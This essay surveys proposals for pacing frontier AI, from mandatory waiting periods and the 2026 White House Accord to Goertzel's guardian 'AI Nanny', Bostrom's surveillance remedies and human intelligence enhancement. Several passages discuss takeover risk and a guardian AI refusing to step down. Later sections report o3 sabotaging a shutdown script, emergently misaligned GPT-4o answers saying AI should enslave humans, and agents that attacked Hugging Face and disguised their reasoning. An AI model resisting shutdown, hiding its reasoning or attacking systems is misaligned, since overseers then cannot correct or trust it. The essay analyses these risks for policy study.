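A waiting period limits how often new models can join the research, but not how much better each can be. Ten doublings make research 1,024 times as fast, and so do five fourfold jumps. If research stopped during each 90-day wait, the ten doublings would need nine waits, or 810 days, while the five jumps would need only four, or 360 days. Companies would therefore have a reason to save up improvements for a few large releases, which are harder to test than many small ones. A single very large jump could also produce a dangerous model before the rule had delayed anything.

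A company might instead release a series of slightly better versions and argue that none is significantly more capable than the last. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, the LessWrong user annawang (2026) proposes comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements are counted together. The wait would start when the developer gave an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact model, which would prevent anyone from swapping in a later one.

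Under this proposal, the developer could keep training during the wait. annawang argues that if it couldn't, it would offer fewer versions for testing. But auditors would still have to judge what counts as substantially more capable. If safety research is exempt, they would also have to decide which work improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find that distinction very difficult, since most research probably involves both safety and capabilities.

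A delay could also let rivals not bound by the rule catch up. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei estimates that the American laboratories are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If older models keep working during a 90-day wait, the tenth generation is delayed by about six months, which would use up the whole American lead at the low end of his estimate.

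But a slower leader can also slow its followers. The AI Futures Project points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. To the extent that Vinge's "someone else" depends on copying the leader, it can't get there first, but it can still catch up. A company that develops its own methods wouldn't slow down at all. A further difficulty is that, in Burtsev's model, improvements that spread between companies can compound across the whole field even when they wouldn't compound within any one company.

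### Other ways to set the pace

Governments could restrict the computing power used for research instead of restricting which models do it. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could be required to spend at least 70 percent of their computing on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the whole cost of work that its competitors could also use, so auditors would have less need to distinguish safety work from other research. But a fixed percentage delays development mostly while models are still fairly weak, when extra time is less valuable.

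The group also proposes a ceiling on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to stay below a limit. The group's example allows each of three companies a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. If the three ran that risk independently for a year and a half, the chance that at least one caused a takeover would be about 42 percent. The group itself considers this enormously high, and notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It still proposes the ceiling because it puts the risk of developing at full speed at 75 percent, in an example it describes as highly uncertain.

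Amodei's last principle, which links capability thresholds to safety, is closer to this approach. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to a system in which auditors decide whether a company has made a convincing case that its model is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make such a case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that with so much pressure to continue, auditors would probably approve dangerous models. Auditors who block only dangerous deployments may also act too late, because they wait until the danger is near.

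This is a strong objection to relying on safety cases alone. A waiting period requires less judgement, because officials can just count days, but it delays safe models as long as dangerous ones.

### What governments and companies have adopted

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits, and adds that the signatories left open the possibility of making them law later.

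The Accord is voluntary, and none of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei views it more favorably, saying it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Audits could be useful later if companies agree to slow down, because they would give each company some evidence that the others were complying. In the game with two rivals, however, a promise without penalties does not change the payoffs for racing.

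The White House also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline might reduce suspicion between the two governments, but it doesn't oblige either of them to slow AI development.

Anthropic has gone further on its own. It has let in embedded evaluators, and it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Parekh reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and that it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

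Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of white-collar work by about four. He expects the six-week delay in pretraining to hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay may improve security more than it slows development. Anthropic says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

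### Who sets the pace

David Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, is among those who object to a leading company setting the pace. Amodei runs one of the companies that his proposed law would regulate, and he has a large commercial interest in its terms. Anthropic went public in November, the same month he published his second essay.

A mandatory wait would slow Anthropic down and could cost it revenue. But it could also help Anthropic, because a company with a leading product gains if its rivals take longer to produce a better one, and a rich company can afford auditors more easily than a poorer one. Anthropic set its own waiting period at 14 days, while Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90. The Straits Times sees this as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. That seems a good reason for someone outside Anthropic to choose the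 length of the wait, whatever Amodei's motives are.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic.

Parts of the plan fit the charge poorly. The rules would not apply to small companies far from the frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company mainly seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for these terms. The charge is more plausible for companies just below the frontier, which would face expensive new duties as they caught up.

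Amodei defends Anthropic's leading position with what he calls the "Race to the Top". When the company adopts a responsible practice, some people choose to work there because of it. He asks them to tell the employers they turned down why, and he says those employers then take more interest in the practice. He admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field.

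Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic thereby draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safety. Amodei accepts that the method also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, so the method doesn't by itself justify staying in front. The record so far gives critics some support. Less than four weeks before the November essay, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its systems about twice as fast as the year before.

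Some people doubted Anthropic's sincerity even earlier. In June it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The November measures partly counter his criticism, because they included postponing the company's next model.

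Other company heads have backed pacing, at least in words. According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, did not. Those who agreed may be sincere, because in the game with two rivals each side can prefer a slower race and still refuse to slow down alone.

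On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier laboratories. Amodei's theory, however, implies that careful people do most good by staying, because they can change how a company works from inside. The July letter supports Amodei's view to some extent, since its signatories were part of the reason it drew so much attention. But many of them also help to make models more capable, and an employee who stays contributes to faster development as well as to caution. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work deals with part of this problem, but only while they remain in those roles.

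### The case for stopping

Some critics think AI development should stop entirely. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He took Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow to 50 km/h. After the November essay, he revised this to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days.

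The comparison assumes that there is a precipice nearby and that careful driving can't avoid it. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a fixed gamble, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and guard their models. Both sides could agree that slower development gives developers more time to look for dangers. That time helps only if they can learn to detect the dangers before a catastrophe happens.

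Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the American lead allowed.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei thinks a year or two of well-used time would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough without China's participation. Even a nine-month wait would only be a start if Lifland is right. It might provide most of the time required if Amodei is right, but the wait his company has adopted would not.

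Anthropic says it will extend the delay to its next model if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. This makes the postponement conditional rather than fixed, though the company itself will decide whether it has met the condition.

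## A guardian machine that holds back all others

Treaties, compute caps and waiting periods all depend on people to notice violations and act in time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed giving this job to a machine. It would be intelligent enough to watch the whole world and strong enough to stop anyone from building a more powerful AI. It would not improve itself, and eventually it would give up control.

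### From steward to nanny

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) compared two kinds of AI that he nicknamed "AI Buddha" and "AI Big Brother". The Buddha would rewrite itself repeatedly until it was vastly superintelligent, guided by the values of joy, growth and choice. Big Brother, which he also called the Singularity Steward, would keep human life roughly as it is. It would search surveillance data for people working on dangerous technologies, and might scan brains for thoughts about self-modifying AI. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of researchers determined to launch a singularity.

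The Steward and a few chosen scientists would study the singularity very slowly, and would move towards one only if the Steward and the vast majority of people agreed. Meanwhile, people might live rather well in small city-states of like-minded people, with cheap food and power. Goertzel noted that the proposal resembles Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, whose robots value human happiness infinitely and human will not at all, but he thought a steward could value both.

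At that time he tentatively preferred the Buddha. He wanted researchers to experiment with simpler AI first, and to build the Steward only if self-improving machines proved too dangerous. Seven years later he had reluctantly moved towards the guardian. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) renamed it the AI Nanny, because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He admitted that the idea was odious, but said the same of government, which he considered necessary.

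The journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) presents the guardian as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters might come about, since people would be choosing not to have a singularity yet. It also mentions a guardian that prevents a singularity for ever, which the 2011 design rules out.

### Five premises

In 2011 Goertzel based his case on five premises:

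1. It is impracticable to halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. A guardian is significantly easier to build than a technology that would very probably launch a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

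The first premise seems to contradict the plan, because the guardian would halt some technologies. Goertzel presumably means that people can't halt them unaided. He rejected Joy's relinquishment because China and Russia would see an opportunity if the United States stopped developing AI, which is much the same reason Vinge would have given.

The first three premises support handing the policing to something more capable than present governments, but it need not be a temporary guardian. A benevolent superintelligence could do the same work. According to *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky expected the first superintelligence to be able to prevent any others. The case for a guardian therefore depends on the fourth premise, because if a guardian were no easier to build than a benevolent superintelligence, people might as well build the superintelligence.

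The guardian must also be easier than a direct attempt at a good singularity by a wide enough margin, because the guardian has to work and people must then use the time to arrange a good singularity. Suppose that a direct attempt today has a 30 percent chance of success, and that an attempt after two centuries of study would have an 80 percent chance. The guardian is then worth building only if its own chance of working is above 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent. A guardian with a 35 percent chance would be easier than the direct attempt, but the whole plan would have only a 28 percent chance of success.

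### The design

Goertzel wanted the guardian to be somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. Such a machine would already be a superintelligence by the usual definition.

It would be connected to surveillance systems everywhere, online and in the physical world. It would also control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. It would calculate which actions best served a list of goals that its programmers had written:

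- a strong inhibition against changing those goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence;
- a duty to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals;
- a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand;
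- a duty to listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel called this a simplified sketch, and some of the goals fit together badly. The guardian must hand over control to a more intelligent AI, but the list does not require that this AI be shown to be safe. It also does not explain who would build the successor, given that the guardian exists to stop such projects. If a strong majority came to oppose the guardian's policing, its duty to prevent dangerous technologies would conflict with its duty not to act against that majority.

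The fixed deadline is also a problem. If people learned how to launch a good singularity after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and Goertzel recommends patience. If they still didn't know how after 200 years, he suggests launching the guardian again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. But the guardian would already have handed the world to its successor. People would have to extend the deadline before then, and the guardian would resist that as a change to its goals. The Steward of 2004 depended on general agreement instead of a date, which seems better, although the Steward itself had a veto.

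### Who would install it

Goertzel more or less accepted the objection that a guardian needs a world government. He said that either one party would install it without asking anybody, or the most powerful governments would cooperate far more closely than they do now. He thought such cooperation would become easier once leaders understood the dangers.

Governments that could agree to put a machine in charge of the world could presumably agree to something smaller, such as a compute cap. But a guardian has one advantage over a treaty, which is that rivals would need to trust each other only until somebody switched it on. After that, it would catch anyone who cheated.

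Imposing a guardian without agreement looks much worse. Whoever built the first one would decide what everyone else could build, so winning the race would be worth far more than the 4 points in the game with two rivals. A government that saw a rival close to finishing a guardian would have a strong reason to sabotage the project. The competition argument therefore applies to the guardian too. Goertzel recognised part of this problem in 2004, when he wrote that some power bloc would most likely build the Steward to serve its own interests.

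One fear is that the guardian's builders would include a secret override to make it obey them alone. His odd answer is that they would have good reason not to, because people who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password. But developers with a working override would command the world's robots, which would make them difficult to capture. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is more sensible.

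### Misread goals, and a guardian that stays

Goertzel acknowledged that the guardian might misinterpret its goals, and called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He relied on its duty to listen to suggestions, but admitted that it could misinterpret that duty too. He answered only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if somebody discovered a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

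Other AI systems might check the guardian. Yampolskiy describes a proposal by Stuart Armstrong for a chain of AIs, each weaker than the one above it, down to human level, so that people could indirectly monitor a machine they couldn't understand. Armstrong acknowledged that meaning could get lost as it passed along the chain and that a weaker AI might be unable to judge a stronger one. In that case, people would shut down all the AIs and start again, which they could hardly do once one of the AIs controlled the police, the factories and the cars.

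Goertzel answered doubts that the guardian would ever step down by arguing that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. This is a fair answer to the fear that the guardian would become greedy, but it could keep all its goals and still refuse to leave. Suppose that in year 199 it calculates that its successor might kill a billion people. Its duty to abolish involuntary death would then conflict with its duty to hand over power, and the outcome would depend on how its programmers had weighted the two goals two centuries earlier. If they got the weights wrong, the inhibition against changing goals would preserve the error.

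Goertzel also discussed Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI would seek resources and protect itself. Goertzel considered the argument mainly evolutionary, so he thought it would apply only to an AI competing with others of similar power. But Yampolskiy describes Omohundro as reasoning from microeconomics, about what a rational agent would do to achieve its goals. On that reading, a guardian has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no rivals, because it can't prevent dangerous technologies once it is off.

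### Is a guardian easier to build?

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute Yudkowsky had cofounded, objected that building a safe guardian would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a benevolent superintelligence. If so, people would have to do most of that work before the guardian could give them more time for it.

Goertzel supported his fourth premise by arguing that a benevolent superintelligence must keep its goals while repeatedly rewriting itself, which raises difficult philosophical and technical problems. The guardian avoids these problems by staying much as it is. He also thought that no amount of work could remove the uncertainty involved in creating something massively more intelligent than oneself, whereas a guardian was "merely" an enormous engineering project.

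This difference is real, but much of the difficulty remains. The builders would still have to describe what people value precisely enough for a machine to act on it. They would also have to make the machine pursue those values, apply them sensibly in situations nobody foresaw, and accept correction. Mistakes would be nearly as dangerous as with a superintelligence, because the guardian would control the world from the first day.

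The strength of the objection depends on what "most" means. Suppose that a benevolent superintelligence requires solving ten independent problems, each with a 90 percent chance of being solved correctly. The direct attempt succeeds 35 percent of the time. If the guardian avoids three of these problems, it works 48 percent of the time. With an 80 percent chance of a good singularity afterwards, the whole plan succeeds 38 percent of the time. If the guardian avoids only one problem, the plan succeeds 31 percent of the time, and the direct attempt is better. These estimates leave out the guardian's additional problems, such as getting governments to accept it.

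Pessimists have more reason to favor the guardian. If each solution has only an 80 percent chance of being right, avoiding three problems raises the overall chance of success from 11 percent to 21 percent, though the guardian itself would still fail about four times in five.

Goertzel's premise is probably true in a weak form, because a guardian that never rewrites itself is somewhat easier to make safe. But his argument requires it to be much easier, and he gives little reason to believe that. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, considered it unlikely that anyone could guarantee the friendliness of an advanced AI by any method. He could reply that a guardian only has to offer better odds than the alternatives. That standard is reasonable for most technologies, but it is harder to accept here because people couldn't undo the result.

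### Goals that nobody wrote

Goertzel conceded in 2011 that the difficulty of turning an AI into a guardian depends on how the AI works. He had in mind the kind of system he was working on, such as OpenCog, in which programmers state the goals explicitly. He thought an AI that closely copied the human brain might be harder to turn into a guardian, because its designers would only weakly understand its inner workings. He expected systems with explicit goals to arrive first.

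The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, which developers train on huge amounts of text and then reward for good results. Developers can give such a model written instructions, but they can't look inside it and find a list of goals to lock. These systems are much closer to the case that Goertzel admitted was harder.

Training an AI model on a narrow task can unintentionally change its behaviour in other areas. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The examples had nothing to do with politics or power, but about a fifth of the retrained model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were malicious, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans.

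The other experiment is closer to a test of stepping down. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model simple mathematics problems and told it to allow its computer to shut down if that happened before it had finished. In 7 of 100 runs, the model sabotaged the shutdown script. It may only have been trying to finish the problems, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a good score. Both models are old and the tests were artificial, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the newest systems. But even a small chance that a guardian would disregard an instruction to step down would be unacceptable, because the handover happens only once.

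Some of Goertzel's requirements have become easier to meet. A developer can keep a trained model's goals and intelligence fixed by not training it again. The model can also understand a goal written in ordinary language, including much of what the writer left unsaid. But an unchanging guardian would soon fall behind new technologies and might fail to recognise a dangerous project. Further training could keep it up to date, but might also shift its goals.

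The guardian would also have to contend with better training methods. In the earlier example, a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train, and better methods reduce the requirement sixfold every year. If that somehow continued for ten years, training the model would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 chip could perform in less than five hours. To prevent that, the guardian would have to stop researchers everywhere from improving their methods, or watch everyone with a good computer. This might require the brain scanning that Goertzel imagined in 2004.

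### The same work without a machine ruler

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how people might do this kind of policing themselves. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

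Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government might close the physics departments, but somebody would work out why, and scientists elsewhere would make the same discovery. Real bombs need uranium or plutonium that is hard to produce, and he attributes this to luck.

His hypothesis is that, if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

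- states can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes;
- no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake;
- people have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't argue that it is true. If it is true, a general solution would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, though one of the two would be enough against some dangers.

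To show what intensive policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers that look for suspicious activity. If they find any, a human officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 percent of its output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, slightly more than 1 percent at market exchange rates. He adds that the savings from reducing ordinary crime might cover the cost.

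The price is therefore not the main obstacle, but reliability might be. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a population of 8.2 billion, that would be more than 8,200 people. If each could destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9 percent of them, the rest would destroy about eight cities.

Bostrom's argument fits AI imperfectly. He discusses the race to superintelligence only in a note, as a possible case in which a few powerful players have incentives to take risks that endanger everybody. For such cases he looks mainly to global governance, and he warns that better domestic surveillance might make conflict between states worse. The policing he describes is for actions that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, whereas large companies build ever stronger AI openly and many people want the products.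 His argument therefore supports an enforceable treaty on AI more than it supports freedom tags, at least while dangerous models require large data centres.

An advantage of Bostrom's plan over Goertzel's is that nobody needs to control a mind more intelligent than their own. Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes something in between, a global surveillance state that runs on narrow AI, which is good at particular tasks but not generally intelligent. The paper accepts Muehlhauser and Salamon's point that a superintelligent guardian would bring back all the same control problems. But somebody would first have to use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other power, and people would then run the system. Goertzel's remark that power corrupts people and not machines is an objection to both Bostrom's plan and Turchin's.

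A machine that obeys its users can thus still be dangerous. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the fundamental issue is how much power a superintelligence gives itself or its users. His examples of dangerous users are Vladimir Putin and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult.

### Temporary power

Bostrom acknowledges that his remedies could be terrible. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who knew that everything was recorded might become timid and conventional. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that life could be better.

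He also explains that people couldn't wait for an emergency to build a surveillance system, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. Governments might therefore build the system early and leave it mostly unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism" because somebody could later activate it. He suggests designing it to work only when several independent parties give permission. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. A single dominant superpower, somewhat like the Peace Authority in Vinge's novel, would satisfy his hypothesis.

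Emergency powers have a mixed record of ending on time. For about three centuries, the Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for up to six months, and they gave up the office, often early. Then Sulla took it without a time limit in 82 BC, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Both had armies that nobody in Rome could resist. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then only Hitler's supporters could have let it lapse, and they renewed it.

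A time limit on a ruler's power holds only while someone else can enforce it. The early Roman dictators faced a Senate, rival magistrates and citizens who would not have fought for them. Nobody could enforce a limit on Goertzel's guardian, because its duties include preventing any technology that could threaten it. Whether it stepped down would depend entirely on the goals its programmers gave it, and on whether they got those goals right the first time.

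Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends nearly the opposite. It proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, to prevent extreme concentrations of power that would be hard to reverse. This would make it easier to resist a would-be ruler, human or machine. But it would also leave more people able to build the next, stronger AI, which is the problem Goertzel's guardian was meant to solve.

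## Raising human intelligence first, or restraining that too

Bans, waiting periods and guardian machines mostly try to hold a dangerous technology back. Governments and funders can also change the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing some and speeding up others. Most writers who favour this want defences to arrive before the dangers they protect against. They disagree far more about human intelligence. Some want to raise it as fast as possible while machine research is held back, and others would restrain efforts to raise it as well.

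### Slowing some technologies and speeding others

Ray Kurzweil's forthcoming book had alarmed Bill Joy in 1998, and Kurzweil answered him in 2005. He agreed that some relinquishment was necessary but opposed giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, arguing that so broad a ban would drive the work underground and leave responsible researchers without the tools to build defences. He proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", in which researchers give up only particular dangerous products. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, which asked engineers not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also wanted more money and lighter regulation for defences such as antiviral drugs.

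This would hardly postpone a singularity, which Kurzweil welcomed. He thought intelligence was inherently impossible to control, so rules about copying wouldn't restrain a strong AI. He relied mainly on open markets and gradual development to give AI human values.

Nick Bostrom gave the broader idea its usual name, differential technological development, in 2002. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses the original passage. Bostrom doubted that a ban could be fully effective if the technology was feasible and had large commercial potential, but he thought people could slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. He favored slowing biological weapons and speeding up vaccines, sensors and protective gear. In a later book, quoted in the forum article *Differential technological development*,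 he noted that funders can influence when a technology arrives, and who develops it, by "turning funding spigots on or off".

Small changes in the pace of research can be enough to make a defence arrive before the technology it protects against. Suppose a dangerous technology is 15 years away and the defence against it is 20 years away. If work on the technology slows by a fifth and work on the defence speeds up by a fifth, the technology arrives after about 19 years and the defence after about 17. One country could also get the defence first on its own, by speeding up work on it by a little more than a third. Vinge's competition argument has much less force here, because nobody has to persuade a rival to stop.

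It is hard to decide which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence on the list to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help them with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today. He has also heard well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive, because they would help people keep up with machines, and others call them obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to influence the user. He therefore wants independent people to keep re-examining any such list.

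Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A lock won't stop a determined burglar, he points out, but most people still want one.

### Vinge's easier road

Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up included intelligence augmentation, which Vinge had recommended in 1993, calling it intelligence amplification. Vinge described it as "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He thought anyone building a machine mind would first have to work out what a human mind is.

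Among other projects, Vinge suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. But chess programs kept improving, and a human partner now adds little or nothing.

The rest of his argument has aged in a similar way. Developers of neural networks never worked out what a human mind is. They trained large models on human writing, and the models became capable without anyone understanding how. Building on the brain still requires understanding the mind, or at least a lot of slow biological research.

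Vinge presented intelligence amplification (IA) as another route to the singularity, not as a way to postpone it. He had hoped this route would be clearly safer, but one of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an improved human one.

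### Improving the researchers while the machines wait

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop machine research and use the time to make people more intelligent. They set out the argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mainly in *Why would making humans smarter help?*

They start from the alignment problem, which is how to make a superintelligent machine reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They think it is solvable, but not by researchers who can't tell a real solution from one that only looks good. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept wrongly believing they could make gold. In most sciences, researchers can learn from such mistakes and try again, but a mistake about superintelligence might kill everyone.

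Yudkowsky and Soares argue against asking an AI to solve alignment, because an AI intelligent enough to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. Humans, by contrast, come "pre-aligned" in their view, with roughly the same emotions and social motives as everyone else. People one or two steps more intelligent than Einstein or John von Neumann might notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Many such people, working for years or decades, might solve alignment.

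People with enhanced intelligence might help even if they didn't solve the alignment problem. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that they could design better treaties and institutions. They could also speed up medicine and other sciences, which would leave less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares insist that machine research has to stop before human intelligence is raised, because enhanced researchers couldn't beat an industry that was about to finish. The blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) describes Yudkowsky's view that human intelligence amplification is a main way out, or the main one, after people have achieved an unstable delay. Amplification would give a ban a purpose and eventually allow it to end.

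The argument relies on the doubtful assumption that more intelligence brings better judgement about one's own ideas. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which the next forty years showed to be unnecessary. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that they want people beyond that level, but nobody has ever met such people, so we can only hope that they would not be overconfident.

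People also disagree about whether enhanced humans would be safe. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) argues that they would be harder to align than machines. Humans are known to scheme, and power tends to corrupt them. Nobody can read their thoughts reliably, or at all without their noticing. Developers can pause an AI, copy it, or restore an earlier version. They also have to get only one set of weights right, whereas each enhanced person would have to turn out well separately. An experiment on a genome would take about twenty years to give a result.

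These are real advantages, but reading an AI's reasoning is not a complete safeguard, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face sometimes disguised what they were doing. The two sides also have different projects in mind. The critic imagines spending a trillion dollars a year to produce ten million enhanced people annually, at $100,000 each, who soon run the economy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine modestly enhanced researchers, chosen partly for visible kindness, working in an institution with good incentives. They concede that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. A small group among eight billion people seems much less alarming than a new ruling population, but it would be designing the most powerful technology ever made, and few outsiders could check its work.

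### Better minds or better people first

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raised a different objection in 2008, which didn't assume that enhanced people would be wicked. They argued that drugs or genetic changes that improved thinking would speed up science, which gives everyone more power, including a morally corrupt minority. They added that great harm is much easier to do than great good. They concluded that moral enhancement, meaning the use of biological means to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, was urgent. If it was far off, people had a reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement. In a later paper, Persson argues that common-sense morality evolved in small societies with primitive technology, and that a morality fit for the modern world would demand much more of people.

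Moral enhancement would have to reach almost everyone who might do harm. Suppose a hundred people want to cause a catastrophe and each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 63 percent. Reforming half of them would lower it only to 39 percent, and reforming ninety would lower it to 10 percent. The people who most needed the treatment would presumably be the least willing to take it.

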